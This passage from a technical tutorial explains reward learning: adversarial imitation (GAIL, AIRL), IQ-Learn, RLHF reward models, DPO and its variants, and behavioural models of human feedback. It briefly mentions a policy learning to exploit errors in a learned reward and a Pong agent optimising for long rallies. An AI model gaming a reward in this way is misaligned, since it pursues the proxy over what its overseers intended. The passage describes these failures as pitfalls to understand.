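|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
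| 73% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.31 |

At first the scores push the learner towards the left door. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere and both doors score the same, so an agent trained from scratch on the final classifier would have no reason to prefer either. If the learner chooses the left door more often than the demonstrator does, the classifier rewards the worse door. The score measures only how the learner's current behaviour differs from the demonstrator's, and successful training removes that difference. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reward function that can be reused to train another agent.

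GAIL works well as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL also needs a lot of practice, about as much as the experts needed to learn from the true reward. It needs fewer demonstrations, which helps when an expert's time is expensive, but it is a poor choice if practice is slow or dangerous.

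### AIRL

A classifier can keep the information about the reward if its formula includes the learner's own action probabilities. Finn and other colleagues worked out in a second paper of 2016 that guided cost learning can take this form, with a classifier that compares whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built that version and found that it learned badly on all but the simplest task. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps:

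D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g and h are neural networks. The first is meant to hold the reward. The second is a potential, a number attached to each state, and it is meant to absorb the value of being in one state instead of another. The two updates are:

1. Classifier: adjust g and h to maximise E_demo[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)].
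2. Policy: adjust π to maximise E_π[log D − log(1 − D)], which equals E_π[f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s)].

The equality in the second update follows from substituting the formula for D. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy is trained to maximise the return under f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

Training again ends with D = 0.5 everywhere. But in this formula D is 0.5 only if exp f equals π(a | s), so f = log π(a | s). In the two-corridor problem, f ends at −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. The difference of 1 equals the true gap in returns.

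The function f holds the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the value of the state it starts from. The advantage already includes the consequences of each action in the training environment, so it becomes wrong when those consequences change. Splitting f into g and h is meant to separate the reward from these consequences, but it does so only under conditions such as a true reward that depends on the state alone and actions with deterministic outcomes. Kang also points out that the result holds only if training converges, which these two-player games sometimes fail to do.

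Fu and colleagues tested the split on small random problems with 16 states. When g could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on that reward behaved optimally after the transitions were changed. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered something close to an advantage, and the agent did little better than one choosing actions at random.

The ant that lost the use of two legs is a harder test. An agent trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, while the policy copied from GAIL scored −59. The learned reward was good enough for the agent to learn to crawl, but an agent trained on the true reward scored 316, more than twice as much.

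Restricting g to the state can lower performance in the original environment. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted g, slightly above the expert's 1,811, but 892 with a state-only g. Users of AIRL therefore have to decide whether performance in the original environment or transfer to a changed one matters more.

### IQ-Learn

Adversarial training requires running the agent throughout, and it can be unstable. *IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids both problems by learning only a Q function. The reward follows from Q by the same formula as in the economists' two-step method:

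r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V computed from Q as in the soft Bellman equation.

For any Q, this defines a reward under which that Q is correct. There is no planning problem left to solve, since the softmax of Q is already the best policy for the reward (with the entropy bonus). Kang gives the quantity that the method maximises as

E_demo[r(s, a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − λ E_demo[r(s, a)²/4],

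where s₀ is the starting state and the last term is a penalty on large rewards, in its simplest form.

Kang shows that the first two terms add up to the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrations. This is the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the softmax of Q, which behaviour cloning also maximises. IQ-Learn therefore fits the demonstrations in the same way as behaviour cloning, with the network's outputs read as Q values. Many rewards fit equally well, and only the penalty determines which of them IQ-Learn produces.

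That choice can be peculiar. In the two-corridor problem, the true rewards for the two steps are 0 and 2 on the left trip, and 1 and 0 on the right, so the totals differ by 1. With a penalty too small to affect the fit, IQ-Learn spreads this difference evenly over the steps of each trip, giving each left step 0.13 and each right step −0.37.

### What survives a change in the environment

Suppose the builder swaps the corridors as before, so that right becomes the better door. The methods leave the learner in very different positions:

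| Method | What it returns | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | A policy | Still goes left 73% of the time |
| GAIL | A policy | Still goes left 73% of the time |
| Guided cost learning | A reward and a policy | Depends on how the reward network divided the gap between the steps |
| AIRL, using all of f | An advantage | Prefers left |
| AIRL, using a state-only g | A reward, up to a constant, if the conditions hold | Prefers right |
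| IQ-Learn | A Q function, and a reward computed from it | Has no preference |

Only the state-only version of AIRL gets this right, partly by luck. The true reward violates its assumptions, because the reward at the junction depends on which door the agent takes. A state-only g can explain the demonstrations only by making corridor L worth 1 more than corridor R, which happens to lead to the right choice after the swap. If the corridors instead gave equal rewards and the left door itself gave a reward of 1, the demonstrations and g would be the same, but after the swap the agent would take the right-hand door to reach corridor L and miss the reward.

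Some settings allow a better assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied AIRL to people reading serialised fiction, with the chapter text as part of the state. Reading a chapter has an immediate downside but may bring benefits in later chapters, so the reward depends on the action. A reader can always quit, and Lee and colleagues set both the reward for quitting and the potential afterwards to zero. This fixes h and therefore the reward for reading on. Their model predicts that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

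### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application, which models the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. The application needed a reward rather than a policy, because a policy would have to give different directions at each junction for every destination. A reward needs just one number for each turn, and a fast route-finding program can then find the routes. The transitions are also known, since each turn leads to a known road, so the only obstacle is the size of the MDP.

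The researchers divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Merging road segments that offer no choice of turn and changing how they stored busy junctions made training 2.7 times faster. Their main idea was to use the slow softmax calculation only for the next H turns and assume that the driver takes the best route from there on. Setting H to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL, and setting it to 1 gives a version of Bayesian IRL with the ordinary Q. The method worked best with H set to 10, when it predicted routes slightly better than maximum entropy IRL and trained 70% faster. The researchers suggest that drivers may think this way too, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest.

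The training set contained 110 million trips. The full reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. The main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality over a baseline that picks the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Rawat and Rust repeat this as a global figure. A route counts only if it exactly matches the driver's whole route.

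| | Baseline | Learned reward | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 16% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24% |

Only the 16% gain is global, because there were no worldwide data for two-wheelers. It is a relative gain, equal to about 7 more exact matches per 100 trips. Measured by the overlap between the two routes, which also credits partial matches, the global driving score rose from 69% to 72%. These gains are still useful for a product with so many users, and they improve on penalties that people had already tuned by hand.

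The new algorithm accounts for little of the improvement. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, differences the researchers call significant at p < 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The form of the reward mattered far more. With the new algorithm in the nine test cities, a simple linear reward matched 45.5% of driving routes, a neural network 46.3%, a linear reward with an adjustment for every stretch of road 49.3%, and a neural network combined with these adjustments 50.3%.

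Some of those adjustments correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for driving through the gate, which helps with finding routes. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the demonstrations presumably show drivers following Google Maps' directions.

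### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is also an MDP, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Developers commonly begin turning such a model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a collection of example answers. This is behaviour cloning, and it has the same weakness. During training the model only continues well-written text by others, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes it has made.

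*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys methods that infer rewards for language models. Text is easier than robotics in one respect, because the transitions are known and deterministic. The sum over next states in IQ-Learn's formula therefore reduces to a single term, so each token's reward can be computed directly from the model's scores for possible next tokens.

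This also means that a fine-tuned model already contains a reward function of sorts. By Kang's identity, supervised fine-tuning is IQ-Learn without the penalty. But adding the same number to all the scores at one point in the text moves reward from one token to another without changing the model's output, so fine-tuning doesn't determine which token the reward belongs to. One could instead use the log-probability of each token as its reward. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, because it always fits the behaviour perfectly. But an agent trained on it with an entropy bonus reproduces the model it came from.

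To improve on fine-tuning, IRL from example answers has to add something. It could restrict the form of the reward, as AIRL does with a state-only g, or let the model practise. In a version of GAIL for text, the model would write its own answers and a classifier would compare them with the human ones, so the model would get feedback on the states that its own mistakes lead to. The model would have to write new answers throughout training, and the classifier may pick up on something superficial such as length. If the imitation succeeds completely, the classifier is useless as a reward for training the next model.

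## How does preference-based learning get a reward from comparisons?

Demonstrations help only when someone can perform the task. Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based learning collects many of these choices and looks for a reward function that makes them likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

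The behavioural model is softmax choice with two options. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards in segment A. With β = 1, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp R(A) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

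In the two-corridor problem, a segment can be a whole trip or a single step. The person with β = 1 answers as follows:

| A | B | R(A) − R(B) | Prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left trip | Right trip | 1 | 73% |
| Leaving L | Leaving R | 2 | 88% |
| Going left at J | Going right at J | −1 | 27% |

This person usually prefers the left trip, but usually prefers the clip of going right at the junction, because that step gives the reward.

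The learner can use the formula to estimate differences in reward from the answers. If 88 of 100 answers favour leaving L, it estimates a difference of ln(88/12) = 1.99, and if 27 of 100 favour going left at J, it estimates ln(27/73) = −0.99. So leaving L gives about 2 more reward than leaving R, and the right-hand door gives about 1 more than the left. Comparisons of whole trips from J show only the total gap of 1 in favour of going left, which fits any split between the doors and the corridors. The split matters once the builder swaps the corridors, because a learner that knows the split can work out that going right is now better by about 3.

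This depends on the person judging each clip by the rewards in it. Someone who knew where the doors lead might prefer the clip of going left, and the learner would then put the reward in the wrong place.

### Fitting a reward model

In larger problems, a neural network gives a reward to each step, and the learner adds these up over each segment. It then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

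loss = −Σ [μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)],

summing over all recorded comparisons. Here μ is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and ½ if they called it a tie. Minimising this loss is the same as making the recorded answers as probable as possible.

Each comparison changes the estimated difference R(A) − R(B) in proportion to μ − P(A over B), the gap between the answer and the prediction. If 73 of 100 answers favour the left trip, the fit therefore takes the same steps as maximum entropy IRL did with 73 of 100 demonstrations, and stops at the same value, 0.99.

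Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the loss, as long as the two segments have the same length. Researchers therefore usually shift the learned rewards so that they average zero.

### The training loop

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems, often with features they wrote by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach work with deep neural networks. Their system repeats four steps, which in practice run at the same time:

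1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips, one to two seconds long.
3. It fits the reward model to all the answers so far, leaving out pairs that the person could not compare.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more predicted reward.

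The system chooses which pairs to show by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this method crude, and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They also changed the Bradley–Terry formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes slip even when the right answer is obvious. With this change, the predicted preference for leaving L drops from 88% to 84%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the difference in reward.

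| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg with a simulated cheetah | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |

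For the first two rows, the researchers hid an existing reward function from the agent and used it only to measure the result. Most of the answers came from contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds per pair. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. For the last two rows, the researchers gave the answers themselves, in under an hour each, and judged the results by eye because no reward function existed.

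Human answers worked better than the automatic alternatives on two tasks. People comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn faster than it did from computer-generated answers based on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people preferred clips in which it came closer to overtaking. In both tasks, people were judging something other than the official score. In another game, Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

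When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, results were poor. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips hadn't covered, and the reward model's predictions there were sometimes badly wrong. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A reward learned from logged comparisons carries the same risk, because it can't be corrected with comparisons of new behaviour.

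The length of the clips also matters. Single steps are ideal in the two-corridor problem, but on the robotics tasks the reward model learned much less per answer from them than from longer clips. This held even with computer-generated answers, so human confusion can't be the whole explanation. People also needed a while to understand any clip, however short. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

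"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, even when a computer supplied exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

### Reward models for language models

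Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same loss to train language models. A person sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the other, the loss for that pair is

−log logistic(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r scores the whole answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers usually build r. They take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and add one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network summarises the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If that part stayed fixed, fitting r would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. In practice, developers train the whole network.

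In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset of conversations, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied with just "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the reward model can't learn from a single comparison which of these differences mattered.

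Two answers to the same prompt are like two trips from J. The person judges each answer as a whole, so the data do not show which sentence led to the preference. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. Some developers of models that solve mathematical problems collect feedback on individual steps of a solution, which is closer to comparing the corridors separately.

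Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where both averages are over answers that the model writes itself. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, and λ sets its price (most papers write β, which here is the rationality parameter). The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that people compared, since a model that strays too far may learn to exploit mistakes in r.

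### How strong is a preference?

The calculation with 88 of 100 answers needs many people to judge the same pair. In language-model data, people often judge each pair only once. A single judgment shows which option someone preferred but not how strongly, so the reward model has to infer the strength from judgments of similar pairs.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, add information about strength from other records, such as how long a person took to answer, on the theory that people decide faster when the choice is easy. Response times also depend on the person and the text, so the method sorts comparisons only within groups where the times should mean the same thing, such as the answers of one annotator. It then fits the reward model to the sorted list. For two comparisons with reward differences d₁ and d₂, in which the first preference seemed stronger, the probability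 of the recorded order is

exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1).

The 1 stands for a dummy comparison with a difference of zero, which the method puts at the bottom of every list so that the real differences come out positive. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose one annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose leaving L over leaving R, and 2.3 seconds to choose the left trip over the right. The loss then favours a larger difference for the corridors than for the trips, which matches the true differences of 2 and 1.

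Response times worked in simulations but didn't help on real comparisons of text. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotators' other duties, such as writing justifications, distorted the times. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Using agreement among four annotators who had judged the same pair raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who already collects four judgements per pair gets this improvement for free, but one who collects a single judgement would have to pay for three more. For text, the study tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether language models trained on these rewards give better answers.

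### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is the part of RLHF that takes the most computation, because the language model has to keep writing new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the RLHF objective in four steps.

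1. For a given reward r, define the policy π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).
3. Substitute this into the RLHF objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes λ log Z(x) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.
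4. Substitute the same expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers share a prompt, so λ log Z(x) cancels.

The cancellation is what makes the method practical, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. Replacing π* with the policy π being trained gives the loss for one comparison:

−log logistic(λ log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − λ log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

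This is the reward model's loss with λ log(π/π_ref) in place of r. A DPO-trained policy therefore implies a reward of λ log(π/π_ref) plus an unknown constant for each prompt, where π/π_ref is the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability.

Suppose the two trips from J are the answers and the reference policy goes left half the time. If λ = 1 and the left trip wins 73% of comparisons, DPO trains the policy to go left 73% of the time. The implied rewards are ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for the left trip and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for the right. They differ by 1, as the true returns do, and adding log Z = 1.62 to each recovers those returns, 2 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the implied rewards still differ by 1, but the policy goes left 88% of the time because the penalty for departing from the reference is smaller.

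DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF objective, but trains without a separate reward model and without generating new answers. Using models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm and did at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the other from 10% to 1%, the loss decreases even though both answers have become less likely, and 14% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, mention a 2024 study that observed preferred answers becoming less likely in this way.

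Gopalan and colleagues' own objection is that the derivation assumes the policy can take any form. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and it starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 2 and 1. With λ = 1, DPO raises θ to about 1 to fit them. The probability of the best answer then falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. A separate reward model with its own score for each answer would learn all three rewards given enough data, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. The example is artificial, but it shows that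 DPO can make a policy worse even when comparisons are unlimited and people answer honestly. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy adds extra variables to the loss, and it consistently beat DPO in their tests on language models.

The implied reward can also serve as a reward model for scoring answers from other sources. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with an ordinary reward model, using the same data, loss and starting models. The implied reward was usually less accurate, particularly on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. They argue that raising the probability of particular words does little for a paraphrase that uses other words, whereas an ordinary reward model works from the network's internal summary of the text.

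They also tested a rival explanation, that an implied reward does worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implied reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the ordinary reward model. Its language model couldn't write any correct routes, so recognising good answers evidently doesn't require being able to write them.

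DPO has many variants. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list one that accepts single answers marked good or bad and another that needs no reference model. A third, identity preference optimisation, deals with pairs on which everybody agrees. The best-fitting reward difference for such a pair is infinite, so DPO keeps increasing the difference, while identity preference optimisation aims for a fixed one. This matters in practice because a pair judged by only one person always looks unanimous.

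### Robots and other long tasks

DPO treats a whole answer as a single action. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and people may compare segments that start in different places, so Z no longer cancels. Two methods from 2023 avoid a separate reward model in such tasks.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains a Q function and computes the reward from it with IQ-Learn's formula, using the next states in the recorded data instead of the transition function. It adjusts Q until the implied rewards, summed over each segment, fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. It then updates the value function V to reflect the better policy that the new Q implies, and repeats.

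The method also needs a penalty on large rewards. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the comparisons but raises every Q, so without a penalty the values can grow indefinitely. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one hopping-robot task fell from 74 to 10.

On eight benchmark tasks with human comparisons, the method reportedly performed as well as or better than a separate reward model on six, though it scored higher on only two of those six and slightly lower on the other four. Its results varied less between runs, and it needed a fifth fewer parameters. However, the reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes learning unstable.

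Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and train only a policy. They assume that people compare segments by regret, meaning how much each action loses compared with the best one available, instead of by summed reward. With an entropy bonus, the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) equals log π(a | s) for the best policy, as it did in AIRL. Leaving out discounting and with a weight of 1 on the bonus, the probability of an answer is

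P(A over B) = logistic(Σ log π(a | s) over A − Σ log π(a | s) over B).

The learner can fit this directly, without learning a reward, Q or V. DPO is the special case in which each segment is one action long and both segments start from the same state.

For the two trips from J, this formula gives the same 73% as Bradley–Terry. But each corridor allows only one action, so leaving L and leaving R both have a log-probability of 0, and the formula predicts an even split. The person in the example prefers leaving L 88% of the time, and no policy could fit those answers.

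The method beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when it had many comparisons per segment. Training from camera images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with about a quarter of the parameters. A computer generated the answers from regret, as the method assumes, although Hejna and colleagues argue that such answers should help the main baseline too. Results with human answers were mixed. The method scored 109 on one hopping task, against 87 and 89 for the alternatives, but 48 on a walking task, against 72 and 77. The researchers suggest that the one person who judged the walking clips followed fixed rules instead of comparing by regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method.

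A more recent approach leaves less to be learned from the comparisons. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that rewards fitted with Bradley–Terry on a simulated walking robot bunched in the middle of the range, and that agents following them did much worse than agents given the true reward. Their method first uses unlabelled recordings to learn how actions lead to later states and to train a policy that can pursue many goals. The comparisons are then needed only to select a goal, which is a list of a few hundred numbers, before some fine-tuning. The method outperformed earlier ones, often with far fewer comparisons. In its basic form, the numbers in the goal are in effect the weights of a linear reward, so the method still infers a reward without training a reward network.

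The methods compare as follows if the builder swaps the corridors:

| Method | What it trains | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | A reward, then a policy | Prefers right, if people compared single steps |
| Inverse preference learning | A Q function, which implies a reward | Prefers right after replanning, if people compared single steps |
| DPO | A policy | Still goes left |
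| Contrastive preference learning | A policy | Still goes left |

Adding a token to a text always has the same effect, so nothing like the swap can happen to a language model. Lacking a separate reward is therefore less of a drawback for DPO when it trains a chatbot than it would be for a similar method training a robot.

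## What does each method assume about the person who supplies the data?

The same data can lead to different rewards under different behavioural models. Five models cover nearly all the methods described so far:

| Model | Probability of a choice | Used by | Mistakes | Foresight | Knowledge of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Zero unless Q(s, a) = V(s) | Ng and Russell's linear programme | None | Complete | Complete |
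| Softmax choice on Q | exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)) | Bayesian IRL | Rarer the more they cost | Complete, but the person expects to act perfectly later | Complete |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same formula with the soft Q | Maximum causal entropy IRL, AIRL, IQ-Learn, the economists' methods | Rarer the more they cost, but having more options later counts as a benefit | Complete, including the person's own later randomness | Complete |
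| Comparison by summed reward | logistic(β(R(A) − R(B))) | RLHF reward models, DPO, inverse preference learning | Likelier when the sums are close | None beyond the end of the segment | None |
| Comparison by regret | logistic(β(regret(B) − regret(A))) | Contrastive preference learning | Likelier when the regrets are close | Complete | Complete |

The top three rows describe demonstrators. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call these three models the most common in IRL and add that real people are much more complicated than any of them.

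All three assume that the demonstrator knows the transition function. Suppose the person in the two-corridor problem has the corridors mixed up and thinks the right-hand door leads to the payment of 2. Going right then seems to be worth 3 and going left 0, so with β = 1 this person goes right 95% of the time. A learner that assumes the person knows the corridors will infer that the right trip returns 3 more than the left, when it actually returns 1 less. But the demonstrator doesn't have to foresee random outcomes, because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, causal entropy conditions each choice only on what the agent knows at the time.

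The two softmax models can give different actions the highest probability. Suppose corridor R had ten exits, each with a reward of 0. With the ordinary Q, the demonstrator would still go right 27% of the time. With the soft Q, the choice of ten exits is worth ln 10 = 2.3, so the demonstrator would go right 79% of the time, even though the left trip still has the higher reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that maximum causal entropy policies can take a worse action more often than a better one. A learner that assumed the ordinary Q would infer from the same behaviour that the right trip is worth 1.3 more than the left.

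### Reward-rational choice

People give many other kinds of feedback. They switch robots off, push them out of the way and tell them what to do. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as noisy choices from a set of options, which they call reward-rational choice. To use the idea, a researcher has to specify the options and a grounding function ψ, which gives the trajectory that each option stands for. The probability of option c is then

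P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(d))), summing over all the options d.

If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average return. For comparisons and demonstrations, each option is simply a trajectory. Other kinds of feedback take more thought:

| Feedback | Options | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or the robot's planned trajectory |
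| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| Instruction | Everything the person might have said | The trajectories that fit the words |
| Hand-written reward function | Others the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
| State of a room | Other states it could be in | What people could have done to leave it that way |

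The person's options affect what the learner can conclude. Suppose a robot at J is about to go right, and the person can only switch it off or let it continue. Standing still returns 0 and going right returns 1, so a person with β = 1 presses the switch 27% of the time. A press is evidence that going right is worse than standing still, but it tells the learner nothing about the left-hand door, because the person couldn't choose it.

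The instruction a person gives also depends on which other instructions they could have given. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would have told the robot to stay still. A learner that considers the other possible instructions can infer that the person doesn't want the robot to stay still.

### Combining kinds of feedback

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and on independent noise, the probability of all the feedback is the product of the separate probabilities, so a learner can fit one reward to all of it. Suppose it has 100 trips from J, of which 73 go left, and 100 comparisons of the corridors, of which 88 favour leaving L. The trips imply that the left trip returns 0.99 more in total, and the comparisons imply that leaving L gives 1.99 more than leaving R. The right-hand door must therefore give 1 more than the left,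 which a learner could not infer from either dataset alone.

This works only if the learner uses the correct noise level for each source. If the person had β = 0.5 when comparing clips, only 73% of the answers would favour leaving L. A learner that assumed β = 1 would estimate a difference of 0.99 between the corridors and infer that both doors give the same reward. A wrong β only rescales the reward when the learner uses one kind of data, but it can distort the reward when the learner combines two.

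The formula can also help a learner decide which kind of feedback to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine four kinds of feedback using neural networks. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and another estimates Q. Each kind of feedback has its own formula:

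- **Demonstrations** follow softmax choice on Q.
- **Comparisons** follow the Bradley–Terry model with summed rewards.
- **Ratings** depend on a noisy impression of the return R. The probability of rating k is logistic(cₖ − R) − logistic(cₖ₋₁ − R), where the numbers c are the boundaries between ratings.
- **Stops** depend on accumulated regret. At each step, the person stops the agent with probability 1 − exp(−λ × regret so far), where λ measures impatience and older mistakes can count for less.

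With λ = 1, this person has a 63% chance of immediately stopping a robot that has gone right at J, and never stops one that has gone left. Jeon and colleagues' model of the off switch gives a 27% chance of stopping a robot that is about to go right and a 12% chance for one about to go left, because it compares the robot's plan with standing still. MAVRL assumes that the same person compares clips by summed reward but stops the agent because of regret. This seems odd, although users can substitute other formulas.

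MAVRL adds up the log-probabilities of all the feedback, so it needs no explicit weight for demonstrations relative to comparisons. But how much each type of feedback counts still depends largely on β, λ and the rating boundaries, which someone has to set or estimate.

Baur and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets about 100. Using all four kinds of feedback gave scores from 93.5 to 100, but it wasn't always best. On a spacecraft-landing task, it scored 93.5, while demonstrations alone scored 115.7. The combined learner also had more data in total than the learners that used one kind. When they held the total fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but on the small grid tasks one informative kind often did better than a mixture of many.

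Combining types of feedback protected against some wrong assumptions. On two grid tasks, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance when the noise settings for comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong, but only 38% to 50% when the setting for demonstrations was wrong. A computer generated all the feedback, so these experiments don't show which formulas describe people.

### Do people add up the rewards?

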